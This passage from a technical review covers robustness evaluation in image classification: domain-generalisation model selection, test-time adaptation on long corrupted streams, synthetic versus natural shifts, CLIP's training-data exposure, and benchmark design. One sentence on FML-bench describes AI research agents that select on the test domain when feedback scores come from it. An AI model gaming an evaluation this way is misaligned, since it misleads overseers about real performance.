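A re-run can also be unfair to the original method. If a method works well in only 5% of the range of settings that the re-run searches, twenty random draws will miss that region with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The method's designers would not miss it, because they know roughly where to look. Equal search budgets therefore favour methods that have few settings to tune, such as ERM, or that work across a wide range of settings.

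Even if the search finds a good configuration, the selection rule may not choose it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that this happens in DomainBed. Validation data from the training domains contain the same misleading patterns as the training data, so networks that exploit those patterns score best in validation, and DomainBed's scores for many existing methods may be too low. IRM's 70.2% on the coloured digits supports this argument, because the search had found a good network that the other two rules did not select.

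Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that some rival methods might overtake ERM with similar care, but say they found this hard to achieve. In their experiment, the published advantages disappeared when all methods were tuned with the same fairly small budget and without test labels. That is a serious failing for a user who also has no test labels, but it does not prove that the ideas behind the methods are worthless.

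Similar comparisons in other fields have produced less uniform results than their summaries suggest. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, training 7,402 networks in all. Every method had the same data splits and up to 11 configurations, with models selected on the training domains. The paper describes the gains over ERM as marginal, but the best method for diagnosing motor faults, MOOSA, reached 78.2% against ERM's 69.9%, and the best methods for recognising kitchen activities led ERM by four to six points.

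MOOSA also had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten of the study's main comparisons with several training domains, though by only one point in sentiment analysis. Choosing MOOSA after seeing the results somewhat overstates its advantage, but such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck. Other gains were less consistent. MBCD was the best method on two of the four combinations of kitchen inputs but came last on motor faults, below ERM.

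*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) agrees more closely with DomainBed. None of the alternative training objectives it tested was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse in one of its two settings.

*FML-bench* (2026) tests whether AI research agents can improve on ERM using DomainBed's coloured digits, with accuracy on the unseen test domains as the priority. If the scores an agent sees between attempts come from those same domains, the agent is selecting on the test domain, which helps more on the coloured digits than on any other dataset.

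### Adapting to unlabelled test images

Test-time adaptation lets a trained network keep adjusting itself to the images it has to label, without seeing any correct labels. In Tent, a widely used method, the network predicts labels for a batch of images and then changes some of its internal scaling values to make the predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their entropy,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

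where p(c) is the probability the network assigns to class c and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split 0.33. Confident predictions are right more often on average, so lowering the entropy can help. But a network can also reach a very low entropy by confidently giving every image the same label.

Researchers mostly test test-time adaptation methods on ImageNet-C or the CIFAR equivalents. Using the unlabelled test images is legitimate, since the methods are designed to do so. But the developer must fix the learning rate, the number of adjustment steps and other settings beforehand, and on a public benchmark can tune them using the test labels. Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, list eleven papers, including one of their own, that give the final settings without explaining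 how they were chosen.

In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues had already proposed and followed a rule of choosing all settings on the four extra corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning, then keeping them fixed for the 15 test corruptions and for other datasets. Tent's published settings lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 53.5%, and EATA, a later and more elaborate method, lowered it to 51.2%. When Rusak and colleagues tuned Tent's entropy objective properly, it reached 51.6%. Better tuning of Tent therefore accounted for 1.9 of the 2.3 points by which EATA had appeared to improve on it.

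The four extra types look much like some of the test types, so this rule does not fully separate tuning from testing. The procedure still transferred to a rather different task. With a second objective, designed to tolerate wrong guesses, it cut ResNet-50's error on artistic renderings of ImageNet objects from 63.8% to 54.1%.

Rusak and colleagues recommend that others adopt the rule, tune simple baselines as carefully as new methods, and start from the most robust network available, because a user would do the same. They also advise testing several network designs, because which values to adjust depends on the design. They warn that adaptation can become unstable over longer periods.

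### Longer streams of corrupted images

Early tests reset the network for each corruption. Later ones joined the 15 corruptions at their highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images, which still ended before some methods failed. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stream ten times as long, called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, one growing weaker in small steps as the other grows stronger. The combinations were chosen so that an unadapted ResNet-50 would score about 34%, 17% or 2% throughout, depending on the difficulty level.

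They also introduced RDumb, a baseline that uses the same objective as ETA (EATA without its safeguard against forgetting) and restores the original network every 1,000 batches. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | Older stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated image statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
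| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Six of the eight earlier methods did worse than no adaptation on the medium and hard streams. One of them, Rusak and colleagues' error-tolerant objective, fell to 2.7% on the medium stream. CoTTA, designed for continual use, had looked safe on the older stream. EATA held up with ResNet-50, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% on the medium stream, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

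RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly and decays slowly. On the four extra corruption types, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so it recovers quickly after each restart. But with one of nine network designs, RDumb also scored below the unadapted network on the hard stream, at 8.0% against 9.3%.

The other methods may have been under-tuned here too. Press and colleagues chose RDumb's restart interval using a stream of 750,000 images with the four extra corruptions, but kept the other methods' published learning rates, which were mostly chosen for shorter tests. They did, however, vary one of EATA's thresholds, and RDumb stayed ahead at every value. The results show that the published settings fail on long streams, but some of the methods might have worked with a smaller learning rate. CCC combines ImageNet-C's own corruptions, so it can show failures over time but not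 how methods handle unfamiliar corruption types.

### Choosing settings without test labels

Cygert and colleagues asked how the methods would rank if nobody could tune them on test labels. They ran each of seven methods on five datasets with several settings, and applied different selection rules to the same runs. The table gives ImageNet-C accuracy for four of the methods. Without adaptation, the network scores 18.0%.

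| Rule for choosing the settings | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Labels for 100 random test images | 30.3% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy on the original kind of image | 28.0% | 28.9% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Best settings on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1% | 14.6% | 31.8% | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 33.3% | 22.6% |

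EATA did best when its settings were chosen using all the test labels, and did worse than no adaptation when the settings came from another dataset. Across the five datasets, EATA ranked second and Tent sixth with full test labels, but Tent ranked above EATA under four of the five rules that used no test labels. Choosing settings by entropy made both methods perform very badly, because it favours the confident, uniform answers that entropy minimisation can produce. MEMO's results changed little under any rule. It restores the original network after every image, which makes it about ten times slower than the others.

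AdaContrast did well under most rules, but it adapts using altered copies of the test images, and the benchmark's corruptions include some of the same alterations, such as blur. Cygert and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may give it an advantage on ImageNet-C.

The search covered only eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (how far earlier adjustments carry over), plus eight more for methods with extra settings, such as EATA. With full test labels, EATA's score could therefore be the best of 16 attempts, compared with eight for Tent, but under a poor selection rule the extra attempts also gave it more chances to end up with bad settings. EATA reached 41.8%, better than any of these attempts, when Press and colleagues used its designers' settings on a very similar stream, with batches of 64 images instead of ten. The 14.6% therefore shows the risk of moving settings between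 datasets, but it is a poor estimate of what EATA usually achieves.

Longer streams also made it harder to select settings. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent scored 28.7% with settings chosen on another dataset and 60.4% with the best available ones.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Newer work responds to the demand for harder tests. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies long streams that include artistic renderings and drawings as well as corruptions. It criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each restart and the best restart interval probably varies by case. *Tempora* (2026) adds time limits because adaptation slows a network down. In more than 750 evaluations, the usual rankings did not predict which methods did best under these limits.

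Progress on choosing settings has been slower. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), which covers outlining structures in medical images, still finds that results depend heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, with no validation set to tune them on. Substitutes for a validation set, such as entropy, fluctuate too much between hospitals to be reliable. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the field still lacks standard evaluations that give every method the same computing budget and comparable access to feedback.

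## From synthetic corruptions to natural images, and the part played by training data

Corruption benchmarks and adversarial attacks use algorithms to alter existing photographs. Classifiers in use are also given images that differ in ways nobody programmed, such as an odd camera angle, a foreign street or a drawing in place of a photograph. Researchers call the programmed changes synthetic shifts and the others natural shifts. Natural test images are expensive to collect and label, so developers would like scores on synthetic shifts to predict performance on natural images.

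Taori, Dave and colleagues checked this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) by evaluating 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard networks, 86 with methods meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet.

### Effective robustness

Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second network scores higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only five. Its one-point lead may simply reflect that it is a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with standard networks of the same ordinary accuracy. For a network f, the effective robustness is

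ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary images, acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard network with ordinary accuracy x. They estimate β by fitting a line to the standard networks, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 can serve as a rough β in this example. It predicts 68.6% for the first network and 79.7% for the second. Their effective robustness is then 75 − 68.6 = 6.4 points and 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points, so the second network is less accurate under the shift than a standard network with the same accuracy on the original test set would be.

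A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers ordinary accuracy so much that the network also labels fewer shifted images correctly. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a network f′ trained with the method to the same network f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training shows why both are necessary. One of the natural tests uses short runs of nearly identical video frames and counts a run as correct only if the network labels every frame correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored 8.5 points lower than ordinary ones, so a user would have done better with the ordinary network.

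### How well synthetic scores predicted natural ones

On ImageNetV2, the standard networks lay almost exactly on the fitted line, with an R² of 1.00 after rounding. The R² was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Most of the networks built for robustness lay close to the same lines, so their methods added little robustness to these natural shifts.

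Taori and colleagues then asked whether effective robustness to synthetic shifts predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard networks, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. No single corruption was a consistent predictor either. Brightness and Gaussian blur were better predictors than most, but networks trained on those two corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on natural datasets.

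Such a correlation is hard to detect on ImageNetV2. Its pictures are ordinary photographs collected to match the originals, and most networks fall very close to the fitted line. With so little variation to predict, even a good predictor may correlate weakly with it. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts, so the small variation can't be the whole explanation.

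Training data was the main exception. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 1.5. Noisy Student, which used 300 million images from an internal Google collection, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted from its ordinary accuracy. These gains are small for hundreds of times more data, and more data did not reliably produce them, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.23.

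Taori and colleagues tested whether the quantity of data alone matters by training networks on parts of ImageNet. They cut the number of images per class by factors of up to 32, and in a separate experiment reduced the number of classes to as few as 125. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness did not change. More images of the same kind apparently do not improve effective robustness, which suggests that large collections help because they are more varied. Taori and colleagues mention another possibility, that extra data improves robustness only once a network's ordinary accuracy is close to its ceiling.

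### Gains that carried over to real blur and drawings

*The Many Faces of Robustness*, which introduced DeepAugment, gave a more favourable assessment of synthetic benchmarks in the same year. Its natural tests include 1,000 blurry Flickr photographs and ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 "renditions" (such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, with the rate for simulated blur averaged over ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

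| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur | Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | Renditions, same classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 58.7% | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 8.0% | 53.2% |

Combining the two augmentations cut the error on renditions by 10.7 points but barely changed the error on ordinary photographs, so an improvement in general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their own analysis, where the combination had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R.

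*The Many Faces of Robustness* treats the blur results as strong validation of synthetic benchmarks. The methods do rank in much the same order on simulated and real blur. But the combination reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur and by only seven on real blur, so a developer who relied on the simulated score would have expected almost three times the actual benefit.

Two other natural tests showed hardly any benefit. One uses pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View. A network trained on North American shopfronts had 27.2% error on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France, where the buildings look different. AugMix lowered the error for France only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. The other test varied the size, viewpoint and visibility of clothing. The methods improved results on these shifted pictures no more than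 expected from their improvement on ordinary ones.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different natural shifts, and synthetic robustness may carry over only to natural shifts that resemble the synthetic ones. They did not test this, but the results fit it fairly well. Real blur looks like simulated blur, and renditions change an object's texture, as many augmentations do. A French shopfront or an ImageNetV2 photograph has no particular distortion for an augmentation to resemble. If this explanation is right, a good ImageNet-C score is useful evidence that a model will handle images from a smeared lens, but poor evidence that it will handle images from a new country. Mintun and colleagues also propose choosing synthetic corruptions for their similarity to corruptions that occur in the world.

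### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, used a different method to look for such a selection. For every pair among 40 corruptions, they calculated an overlap score, which measures how far training on one corruption protects against the other. They then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts, colour and a mixed category.

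They assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random from these categories, varying the number of categories and the number of corruptions from each. For every benchmark, they measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost and correlated these losses with the networks' losses on five natural tests (ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches). The table gives the average correlations.

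| Categories in the benchmark | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Mean correlation with natural tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

The number of categories covered mattered more than the number of corruptions. Six corruptions from six categories predicted losses on natural images about as well as 12 from four, and slightly better than ImageNet-C's 15, which had a correlation of about 0.70. Balance among categories also mattered, since the average correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when Laugros and colleagues replaced corruptions in the 12-corruption benchmarks so that some categories dominated.

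These correlations are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but they are based on a different measure. Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting what a standard network with the same ordinary accuracy would lose. They say their networks have similar ordinary accuracy, but the 21 range from a ResNet-18 to very large networks trained on web pictures. A network that is better overall will tend to lose less on every test, synthetic or natural, and this alone produces a positive correlation. Because this effect raises the correlation for every benchmark, the differences between benchmarks are more informative than the size of the correlations.

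The improvement over ImageNet-C is also small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, the existing benchmarks predicted losses better than the new ones did, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why. They used the same networks and natural tests to find their design rules and to compare the resulting benchmarks with ImageNet-C. Because they averaged over 1,000 random benchmarks for each design, the improvement is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of corruptions, but it could still come from a lucky choice of the 21 networks or the five tests.

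### When ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions

Effective robustness relies on a pattern in which networks with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher accuracy on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that this pattern can reverse.

Suppose 95% of the boats in the training data are on water and 95% of the cars are on land, but in the shifted data these proportions are swapped. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of ordinary images and 5% of shifted ones. One that uses only the object's shape might be right on 85% of both. As a network relies more on the background, its ordinary accuracy rises and its shifted accuracy falls. Anyone who selects models by ordinary accuracy will therefore pick the one that does worse on the shifted data.

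The main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for tumour detection, where the shifted images come from a different hospital. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the collection's creators had trained from different random starts. They retrained the last layer of each many times, varying the random start and the length of training, to produce 1,000 classifiers in total. In nearly all of the ten resulting groups, classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate on images from the new hospital.

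The trend was sometimes hard to see because the classifiers covered only a narrow range of ordinary accuracy. Teney and colleagues therefore also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, penalizing any two that relied on the same features. These classifiers varied much more, which made the pattern clear. The two accuracies rose together up to a point, after which shifted accuracy fell as ordinary accuracy continued to rise.

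A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues could reproduce that result from their own data by keeping only the classifiers with the longest training and plotting all ten groups together, because differences between the groups then hid the trend within each one. Teney and colleagues also found reversals of varying strength in four of five other datasets, including one on classifying scientific papers from different years and one on birds against misleading backgrounds.

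The reversals show that the rising line depends on the particular datasets and on which models people tested on them. They do not overturn the results of Taori and colleagues on ImageNet, where the line fitted very well. They also support the objection to DomainBed that choosing settings on the training domains can discard the most robust models.

The strength of a shift can matter as much as its type. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on handwritten digits with little or no noise and tested them at ten increasing noise levels. At the fourth level, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 97.4% of digits correctly, and one trained with a method called spectral decoupling classified 97.8% correctly. Their accuracy fell to 84.0% and 92.4% at the fifth level, and to 54.8% and 76.5% at the sixth. A test at the fourth level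 alone would have made the two networks look about equally robust. ImageNet-C's usual score could also hide such a difference, because it averages over severities.

### Robustness or exposure?

Large and varied training data may be the most dependable way to improve natural robustness, but it is unclear whether such data makes networks more robust in general or only exposes them to the changes in the test.

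*The Many Faces of Robustness* ran into this problem with ImageNet-R. Training on ten times as many labelled images from the wider ImageNet collection hardly helped a ResNet-50, whose error on renditions fell from 63.9% to 62.8%. Training on a billion Instagram pictures cut the error of a larger network from 57.5% to 24.2%. ImageNet's creators had told their annotators to leave out paintings and drawings, while Instagram is full of them. Nobody outside the company could examine the Instagram pictures, so the paper could not establish whether renditions were new to that network.

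Exposure to particular distortions less fully explains the Instagram network's results on corruptions. When Mintun and colleagues tested the network, its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on their dissimilar corruptions. Either its robustness was fairly general, or Instagram's filters and effects had also covered some of the unusual corruptions.

CLIP is a type of network that learns to match pictures with their captions. It classifies an image by choosing the best match from a list of captions such as "a photo of a dog". It performs far better on sketches and renditions than networks trained on ImageNet, and earlier experiments traced this advantage to its training data. LAION-400M, a dataset researchers use to train CLIP, made a proper study of this possible because anyone can inspect and edit the data.

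### Removing the near matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began by looking for copies of test images in training data. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in its training data and 35% of those with no similar image there.

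That comparison does not prove that the duplicates caused the difference, since sketches with many copies online may also be easier to recognise. The team therefore removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again:

1. They reduced LAION-400M to about 200 million images by removing repeated content, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity by the internal features of another CLIP network.
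3. They removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test image than this.
4. They trained a new CLIP network from scratch on what remained.

The test images were then no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. The table gives the accuracy before and after.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | Ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | None | 50.2% | 72.9% | 68.7% |
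| Without near matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| Without near matches to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| Without near matches to six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.1% |

Near matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. A network trained on ImageNet with the same ordinary accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scored 36 points higher than that before the near matches were removed and 31 points higher afterwards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that some other property of the data, perhaps its scale or diversity, must lead CLIP to learn features that generalise.

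They also pointed out that the experiment removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but left millions of sketches of other things. CLIP could still have learned from these how drawings work in general.

### Removing a whole style

A year later, much of the same team closed this gap in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which set out to remove every rendition. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether they kept their fine texture. They used these labels to build classifiers that could sort the whole collection, set strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted into a category belonged there.

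The sorting showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the 2023 study's training set, or more than 11 million pictures, after all near matches had been removed. Many of the test sets were also impure. ImageNet-R, for instance, contained a fair number of natural images, so the team made cleaned versions of the tests.

They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with CLIP networks trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The first two columns of scores use the original tests.

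| Training data, 57 million images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Cleaned rendition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost almost half of its accuracy on rendition tests and more than half on the cleaned versions of those tests. The ratio of the natural-only network's accuracy to the random-sample network's stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so the team expects it to hold for larger sets.

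The strict sorting discarded all ambiguous pictures, including collages and pictures of text, so the natural set was narrower than LAION in other ways as well. This does not explain the lost accuracy. The training sets in the second and third rows came from the same two sorted collections, so they lacked the ambiguous pictures too, and the renditions alone restored the accuracy.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion, but the measurements are compatible. CLIP needs training pictures in the same style as the test image, but they don't have to closely resemble it. The random sample contained only an estimated 8% to 14% renditions and did almost as well as the sets with two or three times that share. Mintun and colleagues had likewise found that a small fraction of similar training images is enough to make a corruption familiar.

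Exposure to renditions does not explain all the benefits of web data. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which contain natural images, the natural-only network had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on unsorted data. The network may have learned something general about objects from the 57 million natural images, or those images may have included the kinds of unusual angles and backgrounds found in the tests. The experiment can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because nobody has a classifier that separates unusual angles from ordinary photographs as cleanly as drawings can be separated from photographs.

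Li, Hong and colleagues' experiments with shifts of varying strength also fit the exposure account. They adapted CLIP networks to new tasks and found that even a very mild shift could cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy if it was rare in the original training data. Networks trained from scratch lost less. Adapting CLIP further on examples of the shift made it considerably more robust.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

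Sorting millions of pictures and retraining a network is too costly as a routine check. With LAION-C, Li and colleagues try to avoid the need for it by using distortions that should be rare even in web-scale data. The benchmark has six, each at five strengths:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the picture from tiles that are themselves small pictures of a similar colour;
- glitched, which shifts horizontal strips and colour channels;
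- vertical lines, which redraws the picture as bent line segments;
- geometric shapes, which covers it with overlapping figures;
- stickers, which pastes patches of other images over it;
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares.

The test uses 16 broad classes, such as boat, dog and chair, with 273 photographs in each. Applying every distortion at every strength gives about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on them.

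To check that the distortions really are unfamiliar, they measured the Fréchet inception distance between LAION and each benchmark. A network turns every image into a list of features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of two image collections, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the matrices that describe how the features vary together, the distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The distance between two collections is zero when they have the same averages and variation. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

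This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar, but it compares whole collections. A few thousand photo mosaics or pieces of glitch art among hundreds of millions of pictures would barely change LAION's averages, yet they could be enough for a network to learn from. Because average distances can miss such examples, Mintun and colleagues measured the distance to the closest training alteration instead.

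### Difficulty and novelty

Li and colleagues also cite LAION-C's difficulty as evidence of its novelty. Scores had levelled off near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, but were much lower and more varied on LAION-C. Across nine models trained on LAION's larger successor, the standard deviation of the scores was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C and averaged about 10 on older robustness tests.

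A wide spread of scores makes a benchmark useful for telling models apart, but neither the spread nor the low scores prove that the distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues adjusted the strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Any distortion becomes hard if it is strong enough, even noise that was common in a network's training data. A test that ranges from very easy to nearly impossible also leaves more room for scores to differ.

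ImageNet-A is difficult without being very novel. Its makers collected natural photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 mislabelled. Taori and colleagues found that networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. For stronger networks, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A, so the photographs had been hard mainly for one generation of networks.

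Li and colleagues trained one large vision transformer on LAION-C's distortions, applied to other photographs. They wanted to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, but the experiment also gives a better idea of how much unfamiliarity contributes.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
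| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

The gain from retraining is roughly the part of the lost performance that the network can recover by becoming familiar with a distortion. By this measure, the vertical lines were very unfamiliar to the network, and the checkerboard was hardly unfamiliar. Performance on stickers improved the most, but they remained the hardest distortion, presumably because they hide so much of the object. The measure is imperfect, since Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network learned shortcuts specific to each distortion.

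### Comparing models with people

LAION-C also provides evidence that exposure does not explain all recent progress. Li and colleagues ran 11,400 trials with 19 people in a darkened laboratory. In each trial, the participant saw a distorted picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Participants received a bonus for good performance.

The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the test. The two were close on mosaics, glitched pictures and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was well ahead of the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people were clearly better than networks on most of the distortions they tried. The best networks now do well even on distortions that are rare online, which suggests that training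 on more blur, fog and compression does not fully explain the improvement since then.

The comparison sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people for each distortion, so it does not show that any single model is ahead on all of them. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The models also seem to recognise the pictures in a different way. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

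κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Between people and models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older networks. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels, among other cues. There are only 16 broad classes, so a strip of water visible between the stickers may be enough to suggest a boat.

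## Benchmark designs that slow the loss of value

Benchmark organisers can control what developers learn about a test, how fast they learn it and how long the test stays in use, though they cannot stop the learning altogether. The right design depends on the problem. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes internal validity (whether a score correctly estimates performance on more data of the same kind) from external validity (whether the result holds when the test changes in relevant ways). Adaptive overfitting damages internal validity, while training exposure and overfitting to the shift types mainly damage external validity, so a design that prevents adaptive overfitting may do nothing about the other two problems.

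| Design choice | Adaptive overfitting | Overfitting to the shift types | Training exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test images, few submissions | Slows it | Little effect if the types are known | Keeps the exact images out of training data |
| Coarser scores | Slows it | Helps only if the types are hidden | No effect |
| Final test with dissimilar types | No effect by itself | Reveals it | Reveals it if the types are rare in training data |
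| Regular renewal | Resets it | Helps only if the types change | Helps until the new test spreads online |
| Separate score for every shift | Can speed it up | Reveals uneven gains | Reveals uneven gains |
| Disclosure rules | Show how much tuning took place | Show which alterations developers used | Show what the training data contained |
| Retirement | Limits how long it can build up | Same | Same |

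### Hidden tests and limits on submissions

The organisers of a hidden test keep the labels private, and preferably the images too, and score models themselves. They can also publish a similar set for development and compare each model's scores on the two sets. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a public validation set, a secret test of 500 questions and a reserve of 672 that will replace the test if it leaks. A model that does far better on the public set than on the secret test has probably trained on the public set. As evidence of such gaps, *NitiBench+* cites GSM1k, a private rebuild of a public arithmetic benchmark, on which several model families did up to 13% worse than on the original.

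This comparison requires two equally difficult sets. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks in which the solver infers the rule behind a few coloured grids. In its first version, the public puzzles were generally easier than the private ones, so a gap between scores on the two sets was weak evidence of overfitting. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested the second version's puzzles on 407 people and divided the puzzles into sets whose average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point.

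The sets must also be large. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports 76.11% on the public puzzles used for tuning and 72.9% on hidden ones, and takes the small gap as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 puzzles in each set, the standard error of the gap is about 5.6 points, so the result is compatible with either no overfitting or a loss of more than ten points.

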